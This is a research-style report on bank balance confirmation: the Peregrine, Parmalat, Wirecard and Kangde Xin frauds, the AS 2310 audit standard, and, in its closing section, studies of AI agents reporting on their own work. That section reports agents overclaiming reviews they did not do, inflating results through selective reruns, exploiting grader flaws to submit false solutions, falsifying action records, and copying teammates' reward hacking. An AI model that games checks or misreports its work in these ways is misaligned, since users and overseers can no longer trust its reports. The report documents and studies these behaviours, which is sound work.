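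The case against removing the access is stronger than any made to the CFTC. The agency wrote that its staff had not had "a regulatory need to attempt to use" the access in more than ten years, and that practical difficulties prevented staff from using it as intended. The decade without logins therefore shows that an agency with few examiners had no occasion to try the access, but not how many logins would have worked or what staff would have found.

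The login also let staff see payments as well as the closing balance. Under the remaining methods, the CFTC can ask a bank for the same transactions, but it must already have some reason to ask. Staff could also use the login without involving the employee who looks after the client. A question to the bank might reach that employee, who could tell the broker.

However, access protects customers only if the agency uses it. The CFTC could have kept access to a few dozen accounts, changed the selection without warning and reviewed the transactions each month. That would have preserved some surprise at a small part of the cost. Apart from losing that option, customers lost little protection when the access was removed, given how the agency was using it.

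The way the remaining system handles an alert is more worrying. The CFTC says the follow-up by CME and NFA staff includes contacting the broker "to clarify or remedy the situation". This is the obvious step when a deposit is late. But a broker that has forged its figure could respond with another forgery, as happened in 2011, so staff should ask the bank about a large difference before contacting the broker.

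### What U.S. Bank had to gain

All these arrangements depend on the depository, which has no reason to misstate a balance but does have reasons to please the client, partly because it may be lending to the people whose customers' money it holds.

Such lending can be ordinary. FCStone described the usual timetable in its 2013 comments. The broker's customers learn overnight that they owe more margin and wire it the next day, but the clearinghouse takes the money from the broker's account at nine in the morning. The bank covers the gap and wants a claim on the account until the wires arrive. Banks and brokers warned that without such a claim banks might stop lending, which would hurt smaller brokers most. The CFTC kept to its 2010 position that the law forbids such a claim, and suggested that the bank take one on the broker's own account instead.

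The loans at Peregrine had nothing to do with margin. The CFTC alleged in its lawsuit against U.S. Bank that in September 2008 the bank lent $3 million to Wasendorf and his wife and $6.4 million to Wasendorf Construction for Peregrine's offices. Peregrine guaranteed the couple's loan at once and the construction loan in August 2011, when the borrower got more time to repay. Each guarantee gave the bank a claim on all the Peregrine property it held, which by the guarantee's terms included the 1845 account. It also let the bank take what it was owed from Peregrine's accounts without notice.

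| | September 2008 | August 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Loan that Peregrine guaranteed | $3 million | $6.4 million |
| Peregrine's own account at the bank | under $250,000 | under $680,000 |
| The customers' account | over $33 million | about $7.6 million |

Peregrine's own money at the bank would have covered only about a tenth of either loan. The CFTC alleged that the bank counted the customers' account when it worked out its risk, although the bank had acknowledged in its loan documents that it could not rely on Peregrine to guarantee the construction loan. By the agency's figures, the bank earned more than $319,000 in interest on the two loans while the guarantees were in effect. After Peregrine failed, the bank claimed $6,662,505.38 from the bankrupt firm under the second guarantee.

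The CFTC also complained that the bank treated the 1845 account as an ordinary business checking account and let Wasendorf pay his own companies from it. Over four years, about $36 million went to people and firms that were not Peregrine's customers. The bank also regularly took smaller sums from the customers' account for its fees, including fees for accounts that were not Peregrine's.

### What the bank's employees understood

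The CFTC's complaint and the settlement are hard to reconcile on what the bank's employees knew. The CFTC alleged that Timmerman had written in at least six loan documents that the law required Peregrine to segregate customers' balances, had looked Peregrine up on the CFTC's website, and had calculated for the loan files how much customer money the firm held. Yet according to the CFTC's summary of the undisputed facts that both sides adopted in the settlement, no employee responsible for the account understood that it was a customer segregated account, or what the term meant.

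Perhaps Timmerman copied the sentence about segregation from Peregrine's financial statements without connecting it to the account she handled. The sentence calls Peregrine "the Corporation", which sounds more like a company's financial statements than a banker's memo. The bank had no policies or training on such accounts, though it held money for at least four other brokers over the years.

According to the CFTC, Firstar told Wasendorf in 1993 or 1994 that it could not comply with the regulations on segregated accounts. Wasendorf, who by his own account began stealing in 1993, then gave the bank an updated set, and it assured him that it could comply with those.

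### The rulings and the settlements

U.S. Bank asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the law did not oblige a bank to monitor a broker's transactions. The court refused in 2013. As Hunton & Williams explain, the court endorsed the CFTC's view that a bank may break the law by going along with a withdrawal when it has reason to know that someone may be misappropriating customers' money. The court had not yet decided whether U.S. Bank had done anything wrong, because at that stage it had to view the facts in the light most favorable to the CFTC, as the order in *US Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. US Bank, NA* notes.

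The bank won an important point in November 2014, when a federal court ruled that it did not misuse customers' money merely by considering it when deciding whether to make the loans (court's summary of its ruling, *US Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. US Bank, NA*, N.D. Iowa, 2014). But the court rejected the bank's other arguments and barred it from arguing that the CFTC's own conduct disqualified the agency from relief. The bank would have to face trial over almost $36 million in restitution (Bishop, *US Bank Must Face Trial Over Role In $215M Peregrine Fraud*, 2014).

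On February 4, 2015, the bank agreed, without a trial, to pay $18 million, half the amount that had gone to people who were not customers. The money went to Peregrine's bankruptcy trustee for customers with domestic futures accounts. The order also prohibited the bank from treating customers' funds as belonging to anyone else. The bank had already introduced policies for brokers' accounts after the CFTC began investigating in July 2012.

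Customers also sued the banks. Gibbs Mura's *Peregrine Financial Group Lawsuit*, a page by one of the customers' law firms, lists settlements of $44.5 million with U.S. Bank and $17.25 million with JPMorgan Chase, which held the account Peregrine used to wire customers' money to Cedar Falls. The court approved both in 2015. Including the CFTC's $18 million, the banks paid $79.75 million. U.S. Bank's share was almost 200 times the interest it allegedly earned on the guaranteed loans.

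These payments and the roughly $160 million that customers had left total about $240 million, or 63 cents on the dollar. This rough figure leaves out lawyers' fees, which would lower it, and anything the trustee recovered from Peregrine's other assets, which would raise it. The settlements also covered somewhat different groups of customers, so two people with equal losses did not necessarily get the same amount.

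### When a bank may presume that a withdrawal is proper

A bank can't investigate every payment a broker makes. Under the current letter, it "may conclusively presume" that withdrawals are lawful unless it has learned of a potential violation of the segregation rules, or received notice of one, through its normal business.

Banks disputed the wording of this sentence in 2013. The CFTC first proposed to withdraw the presumption whenever a bank could reasonably have known of a violation of any law. The depository banks replied that this would force them to perform "some undefined level of diligence" and delay payments. The agency deleted the words about what a bank could reasonably know and limited the clause to violations of the segregation rules. But it also changed "violation" to "potential violation", because a banker may see something suspicious long before a court decides whether it was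 illegal.

The banks gained less than they might have thought, because the letter also states that the presumption does not affect a bank's other legal obligations. The CFTC repeated its long-standing position that a bank is liable if it "knew or should have known" that a transfer was improper. What a bank should have known is close to what it could reasonably have known, so much of the standard the banks had removed from the letter still applies to them outside it.

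One of Wasendorf's transfers shows how the presumption might work. On June 13, 2008, he called Timmerman and asked her to move $400,000 from the 1845 account to Wasendorf & Associates, his publishing firm. If the current letter had applied, Timmerman would have known that the money came from an account in the customers' name and went to a company that was not a customer. Though suspicious, the transfer could have been lawful, because a broker may withdraw its own cushion and Peregrine reported a cushion of millions. The bank could not check this because it did not know how much Peregrine owed its customers.

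The transfers as a whole are harder to excuse. Over four years, at most about $7 million of the money deposited in the account came from anyone other than customers, yet five times as much went out to Wasendorf's companies and other outsiders. Some of the customers' deposits would have become Peregrine's own money as it charged commissions, so these totals do not prove theft, but they would have given the bank good reason to ask what the payments were for.

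Schwartz & Ballen objected that a bank cannot tell what a broker does with withdrawn money. This is often true when the money goes to another bank, but in Peregrine's case much of it went to other accounts at U.S. Bank. According to the CFTC, the bank's employees had visited Wasendorf's offices and eaten at his restaurants.

Hunton & Williams concluded that banks must now monitor brokers "in certain circumstances". The firm advised its clients to identify which customers were brokers, keep money belonging to the brokers' customers out of any loan agreement, train staff and have internal auditors check the results. The CFTC described the duty more narrowly, saying that a bank need not police a broker but "cannot ignore signs of wrongdoing". It expects a bank that suspects misuse to report it to the agency immediately, without being asked. This expectation appears in the agency's explanation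 of the rule but not in the letter that banks sign.

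## How company auditors came to read balances at the bank, 2003 to 2026

A futures broker's bank now reports the broker's balances every evening. An ordinary company's bank sends no such report, so investors and lenders depend on an outside auditor who checks the company's cash once a year. These auditors long relied on letters to confirm balances, as the NFA did, but US rules now let them read the balances at the bank instead.

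### Parmalat's account in New York

Parmalat, an Italian dairy group, claimed in 2003 to have €4.2 billion in cash, most of it held by Bonlat, a subsidiary in the Cayman Islands. Bonlat's 2002 accounts listed €3.95 billion of cash and securities at Bank of America in New York. Its auditors certified those accounts, relying on a letter in which the bank appeared to confirm the sum. The SEC, the US securities regulator, alleged that the letter was a forgery and that neither the account nor the money existed. Italian prosecutors confirmed that the forger had used a scanner, according to The CFO's *Parmalat*.

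Wasendorf was forging confirmations in Iowa in the same years, but he had a real account and real statements to copy, while Parmalat invented its account. The company also claimed to have spent some of its surplus cash buying back €2.9 billion of its own debt, which investors still held. In December 2003 the auditors, under pressure from Italy's securities regulator, got a three-line fax from Bank of America itself that exposed the forgery, an answer the bank could have given a year earlier.

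US standards at the time required auditors to confirm what customers owed a company, but not its cash at the bank. Erica Williams, who chaired the US audit regulator when it changed this, said the distinction "does not make sense", as Thomson Reuters reported. Most auditors confirmed cash anyway. Parmalat's auditors believed they had, and a requirement to confirm cash would not by itself have helped them.

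### What AS 2310 requires for cash

The regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), adopted a new standard on confirmations on September 28, 2023, and the SEC approved it that December. The old standard was more than 30 years old and had barely changed since 2003, according to the PCAOB's *What Was Changed*. Auditors must follow the new one for financial years ending on or after June 15, 2025.

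The PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023) gives an auditor two ways to check cash that a third party holds. The auditor can ask the bank to confirm the balance, or get the evidence "by directly accessing information maintained by a knowledgeable external source", for example through read-only access to the account. The two methods have equal standing, so the auditor may log in without first asking the bank for confirmation.

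The auditor may rely on documents the company holds to check money that customers owe if experience suggests that the customers won't answer, but this exception doesn't cover cash. If cash poses a significant risk and the auditor has neither confirmed it nor read it at the source, she must tell the company's audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit.

The auditor does not have to check every account. When choosing which ones to check, she has to consider how the company manages its cash and the substance of its arrangements with third parties.

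An auditor may also log in to the bank's secure website to view the account if the bank doesn't answer a confirmation request or its reply looks unreliable. The paragraphs on direct access do not specify who must supply the web address or the password. As with the NFA's planned logins, the auditor would do better to get both from the bank than from the client.

An auditor who chooses to ask the bank must pick the accounts, send the requests and receive the replies herself, and make sure each request has the right address. Peregrine's auditor took the address from her client's staff, so she would have failed at least the last of these requirements.

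The PCAOB also lists signs that someone may have intercepted a confirmation. The reply may come from a different address than the one on the request, lack a signature, or arrive without a copy of the request. Wasendorf's replies would have passed these tests because they came from the post office box to which the auditors had written, and he signed them. The auditors would have caught him only by carrying out the earlier duty to check the address.

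Two other rules are relevant to the mistakes of 2011. If a bank sends its reply to anyone but the auditor, she must ask the bank to reply to her directly, and if it never does, she must treat the request as unanswered. A reply given only by telephone also counts as no answer, so Senator Grassley's advice to call the bank would not have produced a valid confirmation. But a true balance given by telephone would still have contradicted the one on paper, and an auditor who finds such a contradiction must reconsider the risk of fraud and do more work.

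#### Services that carry confirmations

In 2012 Bloxham worried that nobody with authority over auditors checked the online services they used. The PCAOB still leaves that to the auditor. Before using a service, she must learn how it prevents interception and alteration and determine whether those controls work. She must also find out whether the company she is auditing could override them, for example because it owns part of the service. She must not use the service if the company could override the controls, or if they are inadequate and she can't make up for that with other checks.

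This test is demanding for a small firm. A sole practitioner can hardly examine a confirmation service's computer systems, so she would probably rely on another auditor's report on them. Thousands of audits could then depend on one report. The PCAOB requires her to consider how old the evidence is and what the service has changed since.

#### The first audits

Most companies close their books in December, so their auditors first applied the standard in audits they finished in early 2026. There is little public evidence of how well they applied it, because inspectors review an audit only after it is complete. The effect on ordinary cash balances is likely to be modest, because many auditors already confirmed them. It could be larger where a company keeps its money with someone other than a bank.

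### Wirecard: asking the trustee

Wirecard, a German payments company, was worth €24.6 billion when it joined the country's main share index in September 2018. It reported about €1.9 billion in escrow accounts in Asia, which were supposed to cover risks from the merchants who used its services. A trustee looked after such accounts, so an auditor could ask either the trustee or the trustee's bank to verify the money, but only the bank kept the ledger.

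Wirecard's auditor, EY, had a chance to uncover the fraud in 2016. Oliver Bellenhaus, a former Wirecard manager, described the episode to a Munich court, and The Irish Times (2023) reported his testimony and e-mails seen by the Financial Times. EY had asked the trustee, the Singapore firm Citadelle, about €150 million, and Citadelle's answer did not support Wirecard's figure. When EY raised this, Wirecard's head of accounting, Stephan von Erffa, replied that the trustee had meant only "direct cash" and not "trustee cash", and that a second confirmation would surely follow because two departments always worked on these requests. A senior employee in Wirecard's finance department later told prosecutors that they did not know what "direct cash" meant.

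The second confirmation came the same day. Citadelle sent it to Wirecard, and this time stated that it held the €150 million.

Bellenhaus was a defendant and had reason to spread the blame, but von Erffa's e-mail supports the central part of his story. That story closely resembles what happened at the NFA in May 2011, except that Citadelle apparently did send the second answer itself. A call to U.S. Bank would have exposed Wasendorf's forged correction, but whoever wrote Citadelle's answer could have repeated it to an auditor who called. Because the reply had gone to Wirecard, AS 2310 would have required EY to ask for it again, but Citadelle could have forwarded the same e-mail.

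When a record holder gives two different answers, the auditor needs someone else's records. This auditor could have asked Citadelle to name its bank and authorize the bank to answer her. A refusal would also have been informative. Bellenhaus testified that in later years he made up bank statements and balance confirmations in Citadelle's name himself.

In 2019 the money supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines, BDO Unibank and Bank of the Philippine Islands. In June 2020 both banks told EY that the account numbers "could not be assigned", according to a Wirecard statement quoted by Philstar (2020). Wirecard said EY had received "spurious balance confirmations". The banks denied that Wirecard was a client and called the documents false. Fortune (2020) reported that a rogue employee had forged signatures, and BDO referred the matter to the Philippine central bank.

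The Philippine central bank found that none of Wirecard's missing money had entered the country's financial system (DW, *Wirecard's missing billions 'not' in the Philippines*, 2020). Wirecard then conceded a "prevailing likelihood" that the balances did not exist (Malay Mail, 2020).

The banks' denial that Wirecard was a client did not by itself show that they held no money for it. If a trustee had opened the accounts in its own name, an honest bank might have held €1.9 billion for Wirecard without ever having heard of it. The reply about the account numbers was decisive because it did not depend on whose name was on the account. Anyone who had asked the banks' head offices about those numbers in 2019 should have got the same reply. For the years before that, an auditor would have had to go through Citadelle to reach Citadelle's bank, which is presumably why the arrangement suited Wirecard.

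### Kangde Xin: a balance that the parent had taken

Kangde Xin, a Chinese maker of plastic films, had a real bank account, and money passed through it. The company reported about 15 billion yuan in cash and deposits in late 2018. The next month it nevertheless defaulted on 1.5 billion yuan of short-term debt, and on February 15, 2019, it missed an interest payment of 55 million yuan, according to Caixin (2019).

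The best account of what had happened to the money is the Shenzhen Stock Exchange's *关于对康得新复合材料集团股份有限公司及相关当事人给予纪律处分的决定* (2021), a disciplinary decision based largely on the Chinese securities regulator's findings. Kangde Xin's parent, Kangde Group, had signed a cash management agreement with the Xidan branch of Bank of Beijing that covered four accounts belonging to Kangde Xin and three of its subsidiaries. Whenever money arrived in one of these accounts, the bank immediately moved all of it to an account of the parent's. Kangde Xin kept reporting the money as its own bank deposits.

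| Year-end | Bank deposits Kangde Xin reported | Part reported at Bank of Beijing | Actual balance of the Bank of Beijing accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 9.57 billion yuan | 4.60 billion yuan | zero |
| 2016 | 14.69 billion yuan | 6.16 billion yuan | zero |
| 2017 | 17.78 billion yuan | 10.29 billion yuan | zero |
| 2018 | 14.45 billion yuan | 12.21 billion yuan | zero |

When the company corrected its accounts in 2021, it cut its cash for each of these years by the amount in the third column.

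Cash pooling is common and often sensible. A group that gathers its subsidiaries' spare cash in one account can avoid borrowing for one subsidiary while another has idle cash. But once the parent has the cash, the subsidiary has a claim on its parent instead of a deposit, and honest accounts would show it that way. The claim is worth only what the parent can repay.

The pool also helped Kangde Xin to invent sales. Most of the money the parent collected came back to Kangde Xin disguised as payments from customers, according to Kangde Xin's *关于前期会计差错更正的公告* (2021), the company's own correction notice. Take an invented subsidiary with 100 million yuan. The bank sweeps the money to the parent, which sends it through other companies to a supposed customer, and the customer pays it to the subsidiary for goods that nobody made. The subsidiary now records 200 million yuan, and the bank sweeps the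 new payment away as well. After k rounds, if the subsidiary records no payments out,

balance in the books = 100 million × (k + 1),

while the account is empty and the parent has the original 100 million. Kangde Xin also invented purchases and research costs, so its real books were more complicated. But circulation of this kind could explain how the parent took as much as 53.1 billion yuan through the accounts between 2014 and 2018, the regulator's figure as Caixin gave it, when the reported balance there never exceeded 12.21 billion at a year-end. The exchange found that fictitious profits came to more than 100 percent of reported profits in all four years, which means that the company had really been losing money.

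#### What an auditor would have seen

The exchange's decision establishes the true balance but not what Kangde Xin's staff saw when they logged in to the bank. A pooling system can display either the cash left in an account or the amount its owner has paid into the pool. If Bank of Beijing's website displayed the second figure, an auditor with a login would have read 12.21 billion yuan from the bank's own records. That figure would have accurately recorded what Kangde Xin had paid in, but the auditor could not have used it to tell how much the company could spend.

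The transactions would have revealed more. An auditor who scrolled through them should have seen each customer's payment move to the parent's account as soon as it arrived, unless the system hid the sweeps. She could also have asked to read the cash management agreement.

Three independent directors of Kangde Xin dissented from its 2018 annual report when it appeared on April 30, 2019. One of them, Chen Dong, strongly questioned whether the Bank of Beijing deposit existed, according to Ouyang (2019), in *上市公司独董扎堆说“不”*. Chen also complained that a subsidiary had prepaid more than 2 billion yuan for equipment and received none of it. The exchange later found that most of that money had also returned to where it started. By May, Kangde Xin was saying that its auditor could find no trace of the deposit, according to a Reuters report reposted in Investing in Chinese Stocks' *A New Worry for Chinese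 Investors* (2019).

The exchange also found that from 2016 to 2018 a Kangde Xin subsidiary pledged large certificates of deposit to secure between 1.46 and 1.48 billion yuan of the parent's debts, and that the company disclosed none of these pledges. If an auditor asked a bank only for the balance of such a deposit, the bank would truthfully confirm the full amount, even though a lender could seize the money if the parent failed to pay.

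The exchange barred Kangde Xin's chairman, Zhong Yu, and its finance director for life from running listed companies. Bank of Beijing lost the right to underwrite bonds for six months, though the penalty was for poor checks on notes it had helped Kangde Xin sell, according to Caixin's *Bank of Beijing Banned From Bond Underwriting for Kangde Xin Link* (2020). Like U.S. Bank, it did business with the client beyond holding its deposits.

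### Which failures an electronic channel fixes

In some of these cases, the auditor asked the wrong record holder or an impostor. In others, the auditor asked the right institution, but an employee there lied. In still others, the balance was genuine but the company couldn't use it.

| Failure | Electronic confirmation | Login obtained from the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong record holder | Fixed if the auditor asks a bank, not if she asks a trustee | Fixed |
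| Lying employee | Less likely, because a central unit can answer | Mostly fixed, because nobody writes a reply |
| Real but unusable balance | Fixed only if the form asks about restrictions | Not fixed unless the screen or the transactions reveal it |

A confirmation service can establish that a reply came from Citadelle, but not that Citadelle had the money. The auditor must still work out whose ledger would show the cash, and a company that wants to mislead her can put a trustee, a payment partner or a lawyer between itself and the bank. AS 2310 helps somewhat, because under it she is to consider whether the party she asks is knowledgeable and has any reason to mislead her.

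An ordinary forged address is easier to guard against. In China, the *银行函证工作操作指引*, a guide by the accountants' institute (CICPA) and the banking association, requires banks to publish which office answers confirmations and how to contact it, and auditors must write to that address. The institute also publishes audit firms' addresses so that banks can reject requests from anyone else. A published list would have stopped Wasendorf from passing off a post office box as the bank's address, without any new technology.

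Lying by bank employees is harder to rule out. An auditor who logs in no longer relies on an employee's written reply, but employees still maintain the ledger, and one who can post false entries can deceive every outsider at once. Posting a false entry takes more access than signing a letter, and the employee would also have to hide it elsewhere to keep the bank's books balanced. If the bank as a whole is dishonest, auditors can't rely on the balances it provides, however they obtain them.

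Auditors can ask the bank whether a company is free to use the money in its accounts. The standard Chinese confirmation form, as in OCBC's *银行询证函（格式一）*, has a column for whether each account belongs to a cash pool and another for whether anyone has frozen or pledged the money. An annex lists who paid into the pool, who drew from it, and how much is outstanding. Honest answers would have exposed both the swept accounts and the pledged deposits at Kangde Xin. Auditors also use the form to ask the bank to confirm that the company has no other deposits there, even empty accounts, which would expose some secret accounts.

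The American rule, AS 2310, is looser. It says an auditor should "consider" asking about guarantees, credit lines and compensating balances (money a borrower must leave on deposit with its lender), depending on the risk. An auditor who saw no particular risk could read the balance online and do nothing more.

The Chinese form already shows the company's figures, and the bank either agrees with them or lists the differences, so a hurried clerk can agree without checking them. The PCAOB notes that a blank form, which the bank fills in, may give better evidence, though fewer recipients answer it.

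No channel helps if the auditor disregards the information it provides. In April 2026, Caixin (2026) reported that Chinese authorities had imposed penalties of 243 million yuan on a domestic audit firm over Tunghsu Group, which had falsified its cash balances for years. The firm had ignored warning signs and approved the accounts. The Ministry of Finance suspended the firm's operations for a year.

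### AI-generated bank documents

With generative AI, someone with no skill at forgery can do in minutes much of the work that took Wasendorf a few hours per forged bank statement.

In the clearest recent case, a man in South Korea, aged 27, forged documents with AI, among them certificates of bank balances, according to an AI-generated incident summary in the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Bank Documents Used in Fraud and Court Deception* (2026). He deceived investors out of about 320 million won, then used a forged certificate to persuade a judge not to detain him. Prosecutors also believed the documents until a supplementary investigation exposed the forgeries.

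None of the victims was an auditor or a lending bank, and there seems to be no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which AI-generated bank documents deceived either. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a lender who discovers a forged statement has little reason to publicize it and often can't tell which software produced it.

Lenders were vulnerable to this kind of deception before AI. The US Department of Justice charged a mortgage loan officer named Morales with altering borrowers' bank statements and inventing others. Prosecutors also allege that he built websites for construction and consulting companies, listed his own telephone number on them, and posed as a company executive when lenders called to verify a borrower's job. The charge does not mention AI, and Morales is presumed innocent.

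If the allegation is true, the lenders did call to check, but they found the number on a website the suspect had made. AI makes it cheaper to fake such websites, statements, letterhead and perhaps the voice on the telephone. It does not change the balance in the bank's ledger, so a lender who reads that balance through a connection the bank has set up does not need to judge whether a statement looks genuine.

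## What is known in 2026 about AI systems reporting on their own work

Wasendorf and the South Korean forger both intended to deceive. In an AI-run organization, where AI systems make most operating decisions and produce most of the records and reports, a false figure could reach an auditor without any person intending it. The same systems might write the ledger, the reconciliation and the annual accounts, whereas at Peregrine honest employees did that work using bank records that Wasendorf had forged.

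### Shops run by AI agents

The best-documented attempts to have an AI system run a business involve small shops. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, put a Claude model they called Claudius in charge of a fridge of snacks in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the instructions telling Claudius that it owned the business and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

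Claudius lost money, and some of what it wrote was false. According to Anthropic, Claudius for a time told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Its notes also described a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place. Anyone who had only those notes would have believed the meeting happened.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better software and a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive, meant to impose discipline on the first. The shop began to make money. One of Cash's messages gave a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, revenue so far of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25. The gap should have been $12,350.80. Nobody stood to gain from the $63.55 difference, so the error looks unintentional.

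Andon Labs then moved on to full-sized shops and cafés. At Andon Market, which opened in San Francisco in April 2026, an agent called Luna "effectively acts as the chief executive officer", according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna also handles hiring and suppliers. According to Fortune (2026), Andon generally has a lead agent direct others that handle purchasing, customers and logistics, while people do the physical work.

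| Trial | Records the AI kept | Control of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | Notes of balances and projected cash flow | Customers paid through Venmo, and Andon Labs acted as wholesaler |
| Project Vend, second phase | Stock and its cost, customers, orders | The agents could request payments, but a person had to approve purchases |
| Andon Market | Orders, prices, staff schedules | Luna had a $100,000 budget and a corporate card |

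KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* is the source for the budget, and Trend Hunter's *Andon Labs Launches the AI-Led Andon Market* (2026) is the source for the card. In each trial, a payment company or card issuer presumably had its own record of at least some of the transactions, which the agent could not change. Anthropic's reports do not compare Claudius's balances with Venmo's, which would have been the closest equivalent to the NFA's daily check. They also do not mention any attempt by Claudius to hide its losses.

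These businesses were too small, and their owners too closely involved, to show how an agent would act if it had a large shortfall and an auditor was coming. They do show that outsiders can put false information into an AI's records. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, an Anthropic employee told Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had backed a colleague's suggestion. Claudius believed this and ended up announcing that the colleague was now the chief executive. When Anthropic and Andon put a similar machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, people there quickly manipulated the agent, according to Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026).

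### Research agents that overstated their results

Studies of research agents give better evidence on reporting, because the agent writes up its own work and leaves behind the files that should support it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes one such study by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours each on AI chips to invent a training method better than a strong existing one, then compared their results with a recent human invention that neither had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

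Both write-ups reported more than that. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. Suppose a method that does nothing scores 50 on average, and its scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will average about 51.5, and the best of fifty about 52.2. Those scores are real, and the report misleads readers only because it leaves out the other runs.

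While working, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's write-up left reruns out. Owen and Bye concluded that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue". This is much like a broker reporting its highest balance of the month as its closing balance. If asked whether the account had ever held that much, the bank would truthfully say yes.

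Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents write follow-up papers on 15 open problems chosen by scientists, most of whom had ties to US national laboratories. An automated judge checked the integrity of each paper by comparing it with its code and logs. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed, most often because the agent claimed work it had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

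A paper failed if it missed a single item on the list, so failing does not show that the 114 papers were fraudulent. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The items on the judge's list that would catch overt cheating almost never found any. The obvious automatic test, searching the files for the reported number, would have accepted at least 87 percent of the misplaced numbers. A bank confirmation has the same weakness if it gives a true balance for the wrong account or date.

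The judge, GPT-6 Astra, also had a conflict of interest because it was one of the nine agents. It scored best, passing on 11 of its 15 papers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave 30 of the papers to a model from another company, that model passed twice as many but ranked the vendors in the same order. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the number of failures.

A simpler experiment removes most of the doubt about judging. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, 2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files and say how they had done it. Software recorded which files each agent read. An agent got credit for a whole file if it had seen one line unique to that file.

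| What the agent did | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| Missed files and said so | 152 | 13.3% |
| Missed files and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
| Missed files and claimed a full review | 409 | 35.9% |

The agents missed at least one file in 774 runs and misled the user in 622 of those, or 80.4 percent. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58 percent of the faults the researchers had planted, compared with 32 percent for agents that read something from every file. The researchers made the tasks long and scattered the faults because simpler tasks did not reliably produce the behavior, so these rates are not a good guide to how often an AI bookkeeper would mislead on easy work.

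AI agents report much more accurately when they can check the answer themselves. In *AutoformBench* (2026), agents translated advanced mathematics into Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each proof. Their final reports agreed with independent grading in 2,959 of 2,969 cases. In the other ten, the agent claimed a success that had not happened. If these errors were random, a few agents would probably have reported failure when they had succeeded.

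Without an outside check, an agent's opinion of its own work can be worthless. The agent in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) predicted in all 54 rounds that its latest change would raise conversion, usually the share of a site's visitors who buy something. Outside measurement showed that conversion stayed flat or fell in 56 percent of those rounds. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a system that, before its designers built verification into the process, claimed success on all eight of its tasks even though none of the results held up. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 679 user reports, or 10.3 percent, concerned an agent that misstated what it had done. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting otherwise. These complaints can't show how often agents misreport their work, because satisfied users rarely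 write in.

### Error, overstatement and falsification

Wasendorf knew the real balance, so his forgeries were deliberate falsification. Claudius's invented payment account and Cash's bad subtraction look like errors. Neither helped the shop, and the invented account would have cost it money.

Most of the research evidence shows overstatement, in which an agent claims more than its records support or leaves out evidence against the claim. Smyth and colleagues deliberately defined this without reference to intent. One of their possible explanations is that training rewards an agent for appearing to finish, because the people or programs that grade it often see only the final report.

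The Epoch case is harder to classify. The transcripts show that both models recognized that rerunning would falsely inflate their scores and did it anyway. Owen and Bye still thought it was unclear how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion or incoherence. An auditor who found the same sentence about fishing in an employee's e-mail would probably be less willing to attribute it to confusion.

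AI agents have also deliberately falsified their work. Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on mathematical problems and told them not to cheat, but about 14 percent did, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The agents had solved 37 problems when one of them found a flaw in the grading, and within 27 minutes they had submitted false solutions to the remaining 34, tbreak reports. In a separate 2026 security incident involving OpenAI's agents, the evaluator METR found clear evidence in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts that the agents had falsified records of their own actions, according to Smyth and colleagues.

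There seems to be no published case of an AI agent forging a bank record to hide missing money. The evidence so far suggests that an auditor of an AI-run organization should expect AI agents to overstate their work often and make honest mistakes regularly. Falsification is rarer in these studies, but the DeepMind and OpenAI cases show that auditors can't assume it won't happen.

### How a fault spreads from one agent to others

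In a large team, one agent's false result can become the example that others follow. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Its instructions were to report faulty tests and not to tailor its code to them. An agent that tailored its code to pass the test anyway produced a false record of success.

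Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions, each automatically labeled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats did not fully stop the copying. When an AI reviewer checked the submissions, it approved only one cheat in 172, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats still broke the rule.

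Warnings from honest agents worked if they came early enough. After a warning in the team's chat, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record did not label the earlier cheat, but 82 percent cheated if the record marked it as accepted. Similarly, if a company's software had once accepted an invented deposit in transit, agents preparing later reconciliations could take it as a model.

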